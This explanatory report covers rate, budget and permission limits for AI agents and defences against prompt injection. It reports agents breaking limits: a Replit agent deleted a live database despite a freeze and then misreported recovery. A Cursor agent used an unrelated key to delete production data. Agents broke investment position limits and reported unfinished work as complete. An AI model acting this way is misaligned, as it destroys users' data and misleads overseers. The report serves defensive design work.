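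A time limit works even when an agent is stuck inside a single call and no counter is advancing, but it is a loose limit for a fast agent. At the accounting agent's speed, 20 minutes would have allowed about 5,000 calls, or $16,500.

AWS advises customers to set separate limits for each cycle of the loop, each task and each day, and to check them before a call instead of sending an alert afterwards. It also distinguishes slowing an agent down, which suits heavy but normal use, from cutting it off, which suits a runaway session. Both controls belong outside the agent's own loop, so that misleading text in the agent's record cannot lead the agent to bypass them.

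### The token bucket

Many rate limits follow a rule called the token bucket. The "tokens" are permits to act, not units of text. The bucket holds at most b permits, and the program adds r per hour until the bucket is full. Each action uses one permit. If the bucket is empty, the action waits or fails.

Over any period of T hours, an agent can use the permits that were in the bucket at the start, which number at most b, and those that arrive in the meantime, which number at most rT. It can therefore take at most

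b + rT

actions. Suppose an agent that sends emails has a bucket of 10 permits, refilled at 30 an hour. It can send 10 emails at once and then one every two minutes, which makes at most 40 in an hour and 730 in a day. A cruder program that starts a new count of 30 on the hour would allow 60 emails within two minutes, half of them just before ten o'clock and half just after.

The bucket tolerates short bursts, much as a household breaker tolerates the starting current of a motor. If an agent with a full bucket tries to send R emails an hour, the bucket is empty after b/(R − r) hours:

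| Emails attempted per hour | Time until the bucket is empty |
|---|---|
| 30 | Never |
| 60 | 20 minutes |
| 300 | 2 minutes 13 seconds |
| 3,600 | 10 seconds |

Unlike a breaker, an empty bucket does not stop the activity. An agent that goes wrong at 6 p.m. on Friday can send 1,810 emails by 6 a.m. on Monday. A developer who wants a trip limit has to add a rule that ends the run when the bucket is empty, or a cap on the total number of emails.

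### GitHub's settings

GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a service that runs agents when something happens in a software project, such as a new bug report. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* lists its limits:

| What the setting limits | Value |
|---|---|
| Running time of the agent | 20 minutes by default |
| Runs that one user can trigger (optional) | 5 an hour in GitHub's example |
| Agents to which one run can assign work | 1 by default |
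| Other workflows that one run can start | 1 by default |
| Wait between assignments to agents | 10 seconds, fixed |
| Wait between starting workflows | 5 seconds, fixed |

The limits of 1 keep agents from multiplying. If every agent could assign work to three more, the fifth generation would have 243 agents, each within its own 20-minute limit, instead of one. A chain of single agents could still continue for a long time, but GitHub prevents most actions by its automated account from triggering new runs, and a project can set a date after which a workflow no longer runs.

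By default, the limit on runs per user exempts people with permission to change the project's code. This spares regular developers from false trips, but it also exempts a faulty script one of them has left running. A project can remove the exemption.

### A timeout that ended the wrong thing

Limits that make sense separately can interfere with one another. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench, a test in which an agent receives a stream of computing tasks and has to do them all on one machine. In the 20-task version, the agent had a limit of twelve hours (43,200 seconds), and each request to the test machine had a limit of four hours (14,400 seconds).

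In all 15 runs in which the agent had to do the tasks one at a time, it stopped after 14,400 to 14,405 seconds. The request timeout had ended the whole run, presumably because the run took place inside one long request. The agent's own time limit would have allowed three times as long.

In a well-coordinated system, a request timeout would end one stuck request and let the agent carry on. Here it stopped an agent that was still working, with 73 percent of the tasks not started. But the early stop was not the main reason for the poor result. When Zhu and colleagues raised the limit to ten hours, the agent closed only 26 percent of its gap with an agent that could organise its own work.

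Other limits in the same test also did not reliably match the settings. The settings included a maximum number of steps, but whether it had any effect depended on the software running the agent. The machine's memory limit of 8 gibibytes was not enforced. 54 checks of finished work stopped at exactly 10,801 seconds, although no configuration file contained a time limit for them. A developer therefore cannot rely on the settings. It is safer to run a harmless task that exceeds each limit in turn and see what stops it. The test button on a ground-fault interrupter serves the same purpose.

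### Permission to act

The simplest scope limit is a list of the tools and data an agent may use, enforced by a program that blocks everything else. Developers can also give the agent a read-only credential, which lets it read data but not change it.

GitHub's agents have read-only access. To post a comment or open an issue, an agent submits a request to a separate program, which checks the request, records it and applies the rate limits. Projects can require a person to approve riskier requests.

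Permissions are only as reliable as the program that enforces them. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) used seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs can reach. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and software has checked proofs that certain versions of it do what their specification requires. Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's invoices. One agent can read suppliers' emails but cannot pay anyone. Another approves payments and a third makes them, so neither can pay a supplier alone.

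The kernel also gives each agent 20 milliseconds of processor time in every scheduling period. If an attacker takes over an agent, it can flood a tool with calls, but it uses up only its own time and the other agents keep working. Like a token bucket, this allowance refills, so it does not cap an agent's total processor time.

An agent can use a permission badly. Alhindi notes, for example, that an agent that approves payments can approve a false invoice.

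Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, sets out how permissions and budgets fit together. In this design for running agents, an operation goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent's process is live
- it has permission to use the resource in this way
- the operation falls within the limits of the current task
- a fixed policy or a person allows it
- enough of the budget remains
- the operation goes through one of the system's own checked routines

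A budget limits how much permitted work an agent can do, but it does not grant permissions. An agent without permission to delete files cannot do so, even if it has 10,000 unused calls. A person's approval does not replace a missing permission either.

Evidence that such controls work is uneven. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. They describe each level of autonomy by which tools an agent can use to read information, which it can use to make changes, and which checks it cannot bypass. They found fairly strong evidence about agents that look up information and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that make changes.

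### What permissions block and what they cost

Most measurements concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an agent will read. AgentDojo, a widely used test, gives an agent office, banking and travel tasks and hides such instructions in the material it reads. On this test, Alhindi's permissions cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 48 to 7 percent, with no significant loss of completed tasks. Even when the attacker controlled an agent's code, the kernel blocked 73 percent of attacks.

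A much simpler permission list does about as well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for several defences on 76 tasks, using published runs of a 2024 model. Without any defence, the agent completed 67.1 percent of ordinary tasks.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request to the agent | 25.4% | 82.9% |
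| A program that tries to detect injected text | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| A list of tools, chosen by a model before the agent starts | 6.5% | 69.7% |

The list of tools stopped slightly more attacks than the detector and did not interfere with ordinary work. The agent completed 53 tasks with the list and 51 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Progent* (2025) reported worse results for this kind of list, which stopped the agent from completing some tasks and still let attacks through. A list that ignores the contents of a call can only allow or block a tool entirely, and an agent that pays the rent needs the same payment tool that an attacker wants it to use. Progent's own rules also check the details of each call, such as the recipient.

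Checking the details can also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list of approved payees reduced completion of ordinary banking tasks from 100 to 80 percent because it refused a legitimate payment to a new payee. Without the list, the two recent models in that test had each resisted all 20 attacks. This small sample suggests that the large reductions in successful attacks measured on older models may overstate how much permissions protect newer ones, at least against this attack.

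A low attack rate can also hide harm that the test does not count. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules for tool calls. With these rules, almost none of the attacks that AgentDojo counted led to a harmful action. But attackers still diverted some payments to payees the user already had, and in nine runs the agent deleted something on an attacker's orders.

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) assigns planning, approval, execution and auditing to different programs. The attack success rate fell from 98.3 to 7.7 percent. Without the operating system's sandbox, which restricts what any program on the machine can reach, the rate was 30.8 percent, so the approval process accounts for only part of the drop.

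*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how many permissions a system can remove before agents do their work less well. The tasks came from a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Restricting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total. Having a small language model read each task and grant only the permissions the task seemed to need removed 84.4 percent.

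However, 21 percent of tasks then lacked at least one permission they required, so they would fail unless somebody stepped in. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, the figure was 11 percent, but it also granted unnecessary permissions more often. Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should hold up fewer than 10 percent of tasks, and no setting met that target. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should routinely report such wrongful refusals, along with delays and the burden on users, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

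### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated its instructions eleven times in capital letters, but the agent ran the destructive commands after its queries came back empty. By SaaStr's account, the database contained 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company records.

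SaaStr had not realised that the app used one database for both testing and live data. The agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, but Replit's rollback function worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, with a single call. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data.

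To do so, the agent took an access key from an unrelated file. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the account. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and the next morning people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms the deletion on Railway's behalf and says the company later recovered all the data. Crane had complained that Railway's customers could not restrict their keys. Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed but that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

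No practical rate limit would have stopped either agent. PocketOS lost its data to a single call, and a single command can delete all 1,200 records in a table as easily as one. Both agents had instructions against what they did, but instructions don't automatically stop an agent the way a trip limit does.

A scope limit would have stopped both incidents. SaaStr's agent needed to change only test data. Replit now prevents its agent from modifying live databases but lets it read them through a copy. At PocketOS, a key restricted to the test environment would have protected the live volume, though the agent could still have deleted things there.

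Delaying the deletion would also have saved the data. Railway's website already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API, which the agent used, deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A delay works if somebody notices the deletion in time, which is likely when a business suddenly stops working but less likely when the data is an old archive.

A scope limit also depends on correct information about which systems are live. Fortune (2026) describes how Claude Code deleted the engineer Alexey Grigorev's live website and its database. A mistake in setting up a new laptop had left the software with wrong information about which systems were real and which were safe to delete. A permission list based on the same information would have allowed the deletion.

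### Actions multiplied by harm

Suppose an agent can take at most N actions, each action can do at most h dollars of harm, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action. Then

total harm ≤ N × h

With a token bucket, the bound for a period of T hours is (b + rT) × h. For example, a customer-service agent with the same bucket as the email agent can give at most 40 refunds in an hour. If each refund is limited to $50, the agent can lose at most $2,000 in that hour, even if every refund is a mistake.

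The rate limit only caps the number of refunds at 40 an hour. Keeping each refund to $50 requires a scope limit, with another program refusing anything larger. Without that limit, a single refund to a customer who has paid $30,000 could do fifteen times as much damage as the $2,000 meant to be the most the agent could refund in an hour.

When an agent can take several kinds of action, the bound is the sum N₁h₁ + N₂h₂ + .... Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmless queries and one deletion that costs $500,000. Halving the number of queries doesn't lower the bound, but taking away the deletion tool or making deletions reversible removes nearly all of the risk.

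N has to cover every action the agent causes, including those of any scripts and sub-agents it starts. A counter of tool calls also fails if the agent can bypass it. The PocketOS agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, not through the tools Railway had built for agents, so a counter on those tools would have recorded no actions.

### How much harm one action can do

If somebody can reverse an action, the harm, h, is roughly the cost of the disruption until they do. An outage that costs $2,000 an hour and lasts three hours costs $6,000. Deleting the only copy of some data can't be reversed, so h is the full value of the data or the cost of reconstructing it.

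The same call can therefore have very different values of h, depending on facts outside the agent. Crane thought PocketOS had permanently lost three months of records, but the eventual loss was much smaller because Railway had other copies. A developer can use a backup as a reason to set h low only if the agent cannot also delete the backup.

Restarting an agent from a saved state does not undo what it has done to other systems. After a crash, it may also be unclear whether a payment or deletion went through. Zhang's design records such an outcome as unknown, counts it against the budget and does not automatically retry the action, which avoids paying someone twice.

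Disclosing a secret is even harder to quantify. One email can contain an entire customer list, so h depends on how much the agent can read. Nobody can reliably recall the email once it is sent. A company can change a leaked password but not a customer's medical history. If a thief uses the password before the company changes it, the thief's actions do not count towards the agent's N.

Rate limits also protect secrets poorly because the first disclosure does most of the harm. Cutting an agent from 40 emails a day to one barely helps if that one contains the customer list. Read-only access does not solve the problem either if the agent can send out what it reads. In one NOMOS test, an agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request. The written policy did not forbid this, so the rules let the email through.

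### Harmless actions that do damage together

The bound also assumes that the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action. Reading a private file and posting a public comment are each harmless alone, but an agent that does both can publish the file. Because h is zero for each action, N × h is also zero, even though the two actions together can cause harm.

Alhindi describes an attack of this kind on an agent that was reading bug reports in a public software project. One report contained instructions to copy data from private projects into a public proposal, and the agent's key gave it access to all of those projects. Meta's rule of thumb for preventing such attacks is that an agent should have no more than two of these three abilities: reading text from untrusted sources, reaching private data, and changing things or sending information out.

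Such combinations are harder to find in teams of agents, because each agent may follow the rule while the team breaks it. Alhindi's system checks the whole team's permissions before the team starts work, and it found unsafe combinations that checking each agent separately had missed. The method suits fixed teams, such as an accounts office, because nobody can change the permissions while the system is running.

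One way to repair the bound is to add a term for pairs. If any two actions can together do up to g dollars of extra harm, the total is at most

Nh + gN(N − 1)/2

Forty actions make 780 pairs. With h at $50 and g at $100, the bound rises from $2,000 to $80,000. Halving the number of actions cuts the bound to a quarter, $20,000, so a rate limit is more useful here than it was for separate harms. But g is hard to estimate, and some harmful combinations involve three or more actions.

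Alternatively, h can stand for the most harm that an action could add, whatever the agent has already done. The total harm is then the sum of what each action added, so the bound N × h holds without assuming that harms are independent. However, h is harder to estimate because it has to account for earlier actions. If an agent can read the customer database, for example, h for sending one email is as large as the harm from leaking all the customers' data.

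Noyan tested bans on certain dangerous combinations of permissions as a fallback for when the model that grants permissions is not working. In three departments, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 percent of the weighted permissions but also blocked 6 to 31 percent of legitimate tasks. One reason is that the bans applied to all the permissions a task might need, whether or not the agent would use them in a harmful order.

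*SPA* (2026) instead tracks where information comes from and prevents untrusted text from determining the details of a sensitive action. None of 949 attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 percent. The rest of the system had already stopped all but four of the attacks, so this last step was not worth the drop in completed tasks unless one of those four could have done very serious harm.

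Dividing the work among agents, as in Alhindi's accounts team, means fewer lost tasks. But it does not separate the agents completely, because the kernel controls which of them can exchange messages but not what the messages contain. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email can still pass from the agent that reads it to the one that approves the payment.

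## How agents respond to limits and what happens after a stop

An AI agent may work differently if it knows about a limit, much as traders may sell before a trading halt, whereas the current in a wire is the same whatever fuse protects it. Orseau and Armstrong's work on safe interruptibility concerns what an agent learns from stops over a long period of training. A language-model agent can also react within a single run, because its instructions may state the budget or a counter may show what remains.

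### Telling an agent its budget

The most careful test so far found no benefit from telling agents about a cap. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) had a model repair small faulty programs. On each turn the model submitted a complete program and received the number of hidden tests the program had passed. The main experiment ran each of 136 tasks four times in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts.

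In some runs the instructions stated the budget, and in others they contained a placebo sentence of similar length that described the task as one of a batch of automated evaluations.

| Enforced cap | Added sentence | Successful runs | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 73.5% | 13,720 |
| None | Budget | 76.5% | 12,136 |
| 1,532 tokens | None | 53.5% | 1,179 |
| 1,532 tokens | Placebo | 60.7% | 992 |
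| 1,532 tokens | Budget | 57.9% | 1,053 |

The cap itself lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per success to about a twelfth. Much of that saving came from ending hopeless runs. A quarter of the runs without a cap ran until they reached a hidden safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and by a rough calculation these runs used more than four-fifths of all the tokens.

With the cap in place, the success rate was 4.4 points higher with the budget stated than with nothing added. The irrelevant placebo raised it by 7.2 points, so the gain did not come from knowing the budget. With a tighter cap, stating the budget did slightly worse than the placebo. A countdown on every turn did no better than a neutral message.

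These agents had little to plan, since every turn was a complete attempt, and the model was fairly small. A budget may be more useful to an agent that can choose between steps that use more or less of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with web-search agents in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*. After each tool call, a counter showed the agent how many searches and page visits it had left. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions.

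On one set of very hard questions, an agent with a budget of ten calls per tool answered 12.8 percent correctly with the counter, at 6.8 cents a question, and 10.3 percent without it, at 5.2 cents. Without the counter, the agent needed a budget of 100 calls and 9.9 cents a question to do about as well as it did with the counter and ten calls. The agents with the counter also received advice on how to search with a large or small budget. There was no placebo, so the advice may account for some of the gain.

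### Stopping too late or too early

An agent may treat its budget as a target. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a 2026 paper, small models had to answer questions using a source that kept failing. When the instructions gave them eight actions, they typically answered on the eighth, and when the budget was 16, they answered on the 16th. With the larger budget, they made about twice as many calls to the useless source and were no more successful.

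Other agents leave most of their budget unused. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their remaining tokens, computing power and time at any moment. Both spent less than half of their budget for model use. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Agents are also bad at estimating how much budget they need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs to five models and asked them at each step how much more of the budget the task would take, or whether it had become impossible. Every model underestimated more often than it overestimated on all four kinds of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted that success was possible more than 70 percent of the time after 60 percent of the budget was gone.

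Even these late warnings could save money. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending a run the first time the model called the task impossible would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of those runs would have succeeded. An agent's own judgement could therefore be useful for stopping runs early, as long as a hard cap remains as a backup.

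The clearest case of rushed work near a limit involves the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even though it often had plenty of room left. To fix this, Cognition enabled a window of a million tokens but used only 200,000 of them.

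Anthropic, which makes the model, dealt with the same problem by starting a fresh agent with written notes on the state of the work. *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the next model Anthropic tried, Claude Opus 4.5, no longer finished early, so the restarts were unnecessary. A developer therefore has to test how each new model reacts to a limit.

Agents also report unfinished work as complete when no limit is near. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) examined 124 runs that agents ended before their time ran out. In some of them, the agent did most of the task, wrongly judged it finished and stopped with a lot of time left. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward reports that look complete without checking whether the work is finished. None of these studies measured whether false reports become more common as a limit approaches.

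### When a target conflicts with a rule

Planning within a budget helps when the agent drops low-value steps, asks for more money or openly reports a partial result, but does harm when the agent saves money by skipping a safety check. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that this can happen when an agent has too little time or money for both the task and the required checks. In their travel-planning test, agents broke more of the user's rules when tasks ran past fifty steps or the tools became unreliable. This is indirect evidence about budgets, since neither condition was a spending cap.

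*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) provides stronger evidence that agents break limits to reach a goal. In one of its simulations, an agent managed investments under a rule that limited the size of its positions. All eight models refused when a user asked them outright to exceed the limit. When they had a target for returns but no such request, two models exceeded the limit in 92 and 94 percent of their trades, and two more did so over 30 percent of the time.

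A developer who tested those models only by asking them to break the rule would have thought they were safe. The limit should be in the program that places the trades, which can refuse an order regardless of the agent's reasons. In tests, some models have also used resources outside their permitted environment.

### Harm that stays below every limit

An agent can do a lot of harm without exceeding any single limit. Suppose a company lets each agent pay out up to $1,000 a day without approval. An agent with a false invoice for $9,000 finds that the full payment fails but smaller ones go through. It could pay the whole invoice in nine days, or in one day with nine sub-agents. It need not intend any harm, and may only be trying to finish its task.

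If m agents each have a daily limit of L dollars, they can pay out

m × L × D

dollars in D days. For ten agents and 30 days, that comes to $300,000. This differs from parallel overspending, in which simultaneous calls break a shared cap, because here every limit works exactly as designed.

The remedy is to keep shared totals. A sub-agent's spending should count against the budget of the agent that started it, as it does in Zhang's design, so that starting more agents does not increase the money available. The company also needs totals for longer periods. If all its agents together also had a limit of $3,000 a month, payments on the false invoice would stop after $3,000. A total for each supplier would catch payments that several departments made separately.

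For this to work, somebody has to know which accounts belong together. US banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. A bank can add up one customer's deposits, but it will miss those the customer makes at another bank. Likewise, no AI provider can see the total activity of a person who uses five providers. The providers could find out by sharing customer records, but that would seriously reduce privacy.

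Shared totals also cause more false trips, because twenty agents doing legitimate work can together use up a monthly limit as easily as one agent paying a false invoice.

### When stopping is the danger

An open circuit is usually safe because a wire without current gives off no heat. But the US wiring code does not require overload protection where cutting the power would create a hazard, as with fire pumps and the magnets that lift scrap metal. Ruining a pump's wiring is better than losing the water during a fire. The code still requires protection against short circuits in these cases.

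Many agents' tasks have points where stopping can cause harm. An agent that is changing a patient's medication might cancel the old prescription and reach its cap before ordering the new one. If an agent stops after charging a customer but before recording the order, the customer has paid and will receive nothing.

A data migration shows the problem in more detail. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts from an old database to a new one, in 100 batches of 1,000. It copies each batch to the new database and then deletes it from the old one. Its spending cap trips when it has copied batch 62 but not yet deleted it:

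| Where the accounts are | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the new database | 61,000 |
| In both | 1,000 |
| Only in the old database | 38,000 |

The company's website locks out 61,000 customers if it uses the old database and 38,000 if it uses the new one. A customer in batch 62 may change her address in one copy but not the other. The company would have been better off if the agent had never started, or if it had gone about 60 percent over its budget and finished the other 38 batches.

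### Making the work safe to interrupt

Databases guard against half-finished changes with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. If the agent copies a batch and records "batch 62 copied" in one transaction, a stop can't leave the batch half copied, and the next agent knows where to continue.

It is safer for the agent to copy everything first, while the website continues to use the old database. Somebody then checks the copy, switches the website to the new database and later deletes the old data. A stop at batch 62 would only delay the migration, although the agent must also copy any changes customers make in the meantime. Putting the whole migration into one transaction would be simpler, but it could lock customers out of their accounts for hours, and a stop near the end would waste all the work. An ordinary transaction also covers only one database,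 so it cannot tie the copy in the new database to the deletion from the old one.

The next agent may repeat a step because it can't tell whether the step went through. This is harmless if the step is repeatable, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. "Set the balance to $40" is repeatable, but "add $5 to the balance" is not. A payment becomes repeatable if the agent sends a unique reference with it, so that the payment company can recognise and ignore a second request. Zhang's design records every outside action before sending it. After a crash, it can request a receipt from the other service if that service offers one.

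Rollback, or returning to an earlier state, is easy in the reordered migration because the company can delete the new copies and start again. Actions outside the database are harder to undo. If the agent has e-mailed 62,000 customers about their new accounts, the company can only send a correction.

Someone also has to know what the agent had done before it stopped. Anthropic's hosted agents keep a log of events outside the program that runs the agent, so a new program can resume from the last event. An agent's own notes are less reliable. When Cognition relied on a model's notes to itself, the notes sometimes left out important details of the task.

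### A reserve and staged warnings

An abrupt stop can waste all the work an agent has done. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), agents searched for medical evidence with a cap of 40 messages, and 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer. The researchers then raised the cap to 80 for the three agents that had most often reached the old one. Of 42 runs that the lower cap had cut off, 20 finished with more than 40 messages and seven ran out of messages again. The other 15 finished within 40 messages on the new attempt, so whether a run reached the cap depended largely on chance.

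A larger token budget does not always help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) repeated 21 runs that had used up a budget of 5 million tokens, this time without the limit. Some agents did much better, but many weak results were not due to the budget.

A developer can avoid an abrupt stop by keeping a reserve for an orderly shutdown. If the cap is B, another batch costs at most c and the shutdown costs at most f, the program starts the batch only when

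money already spent + c + f ≤ B

If the cap is $10, each batch costs up to 15 cents and shutdown costs up to 60 cents, the last batch must start before spending passes $9.25. The agent then uses the 60-cent reserve to complete or undo any unfinished step, release locked records and report where it stopped. The program should refuse any other action during shutdown, or the agent may spend the reserve on more work.

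*Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) reserves part of a search agent's budget for the final answer. If the remaining share of the budget falls below a set level before the agent has an answer, the program ends the search and has the model answer from what it has found. This avoids an empty result, but the user should know that the search was incomplete.

The program can also give warnings before the shutdown. At $7 it might notify a person, who can raise the cap if the work is going well. At $8.50 it might instruct the agent to start only tasks it can finish cheaply. The shutdown begins at about $9.25, and at $10 the program blocks all further calls.

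Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a feature that shows some Claude models a countdown of their remaining tokens, can serve as one of the early stages. The model may exceed this budget if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than finishing it, so the developer still needs a hard cap. Anthropic's June 2026 instructions warned that a model might refuse a task, reduce its scope or stop early if the budget is far too small. The company advises developers to measure normal use first and start with a budget that covers about 99 percent of tasks.

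After a warning, the program should check the result directly instead of relying on the agent's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to give several kinds of database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for some tables. For the customer accounts, a program could compare every record in the two databases before anyone deletes the old one.

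### Manual resets, timed resets and refills

After a limit trips, a person or an automatic process has to restore service. A manual reset lets a person look for the cause first, but service stays off until that person arrives. People who face frequent false trips may also reset without looking for the cause, or raise the limit, as householders did when they fitted larger fuses.

Fairvisor's *Circuit Breaker*, the manual for a program that controls requests to online services, describes a breaker that trips when usage over about a minute reaches a threshold. By default the breaker stays open until somebody resets it, but a developer can set it to close again after a fixed time. The manual's example for AI agents has a threshold of 10,000 tokens a minute and a reset after ten minutes.

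Suppose a faulty agent uses 60,000 tokens a minute, at $10 per million, from 6 p.m. on Friday until somebody notices at 9 a.m. on Monday. It reaches the threshold in ten seconds, having spent 10 cents. With a timed reset, it does so again about every ten minutes, or 372 times over the weekend. The table compares this with a prepaid wallet that has no breaker and refills itself. Its last column shows what happens if the Friday trip was a mistake:

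| Method | Cost of a real fault | Outage after a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reset | $0.10 | 63 hours |
| Reset after ten minutes | $37 | 10 minutes |
| Wallet that refills itself | $2,268 | None |

The timed reset looks like a good compromise for an agent that only uses tokens, but it would be a poor choice for one that deletes files, because each reset would allow another ten seconds of deletions. A developer can also limit the number of automatic resets. Utilities do this on overhead power lines, where many faults are brief, such as a branch touching a wire. A device called a recloser restores the power a few times, then leaves it off until a crew arrives.

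A wallet that refills itself is not a trip limit, because running out of money no longer stops the agent. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that this happened over a weekend to Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio. The wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it was empty, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026).

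Refills are useful to a business that doesn't want its service to stop over an unpaid $20. *Maxio launches Wallets for prepaid credit tracking* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a product that Maxio itself released a month later, with automatic top-ups and alerts before the balance runs out. Capping the number of refills would restore the limit. If a wallet starts with $1,000 and allows one $1,000 refill a month, it can lose at most $2,000 in that month.

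### Tripping a limit on purpose

An attacker can shut down a service by triggering the limit that protects it. Websites that lock an account after five wrong passwords have long had this problem, since anyone who knows the username can lock the owner out.

Suppose a shop has a public chat agent behind a single breaker with the settings in Fairvisor's example. An attacker who gets the agent to use 10,000 tokens within a minute blocks every customer for the next ten minutes. Doing this 142 times would keep the agent offline for nearly a whole day. The tokens would cost the shop about $14, and without the breaker that would be the only harm.

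A separate limit for each customer makes the attack harder, because an attacker with one account blocks only that account. Fairvisor's breaker can count each customer's use separately. If each account may use 1,000 tokens a minute and the total limit is 10,000, the attacker needs ten accounts to reach the total. That is little protection if accounts are free, but more if each one requires a payment card.

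The defences against divided harm and deliberate tripping therefore conflict. A shared total catches harm that an agent spreads over many accounts, but it lets a few accounts use up an allowance that everyone depends on. An operator can reduce this conflict by setting aside part of the total for essential work. A hospital might give the agent that handles urgent prescriptions its own allowance, so that too many questions to the public website could not stop that agent.

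## Choosing the threshold and writing the rules for agents

A developer who caps a task at $10 has usually chosen that number by judgement, without measuring whether anything changes there. The 1897 electrical code's limit of 12 amperes for a thin wire was also a judgement, but it started from the fact that rubber insulation wears out sooner when warm. An agent's owner can base the limit on the loss they can bear, the agent's normal usage, or tests of when its activity begins to do harm. These methods can give very different limits.

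### Loss, normal use and the onset of harm

The bearable loss is the easiest to work out. Suppose a company runs 50 agents at once and can afford to lose $500 in one night. The agents might all fail together, for instance because they share a broken tool, so each agent's cap can be at most $10. The company can calculate this without any records, but the calculation doesn't show whether $10 is enough for an agent to do its job.

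To keep false trips rare, the developer has to set the cap above the cost of nearly all past runs. But the developer can't learn anything about harm from those costs.

The nearest equivalent to testing a wire until it melts is to increase an agent's activity on a copy of the real system until something goes wrong. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, mentions agents that overwhelm other systems with requests. In such a test, a company might find that its booking database answers customers promptly as long as agents send it no more than 200 queries a second. It could then use that measurement to set a rate limit of 100, which would leave a good margin.

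Such a test works only if the harm starts at an identifiable point. A runaway bill has no such point, because the eleventh dollar does about as much harm as the tenth. Deleting the only copy of a file does harm at the first action, so the threshold would be zero, and the agent should not have permission to delete the file.

A developer usually needs more than one of these figures. The loss the developer can bear and the point where harm begins set upper bounds on the limit, and normal use sets a lower one. If normal use is above an upper bound, no limit will work, and the developer has to change the task. Splitting it into smaller parts or keeping backups that the agent cannot reach may help.

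### A cap based on past runs

The costs of an agent's runs are often lopsided, with many cheap runs and a few expensive ones. A common model for such data is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve. If the median cost is m and the natural logarithm of the cost has a standard deviation of σ, a given share of runs will cost less than

m × e^(zσ)

where z is 2.326 for 99 percent of runs and 3.090 for 99.9 percent. The table takes a median of $0.50 and a σ of 1, which makes the average cost about $0.82.

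| Cap | Multiple of the median | Normal runs falsely stopped, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 2 | 244 |
| $2.59 | 5.2 | 50 |
| $5.12 | 10.2 | 10 |
| $10.99 | 22 | 1 |

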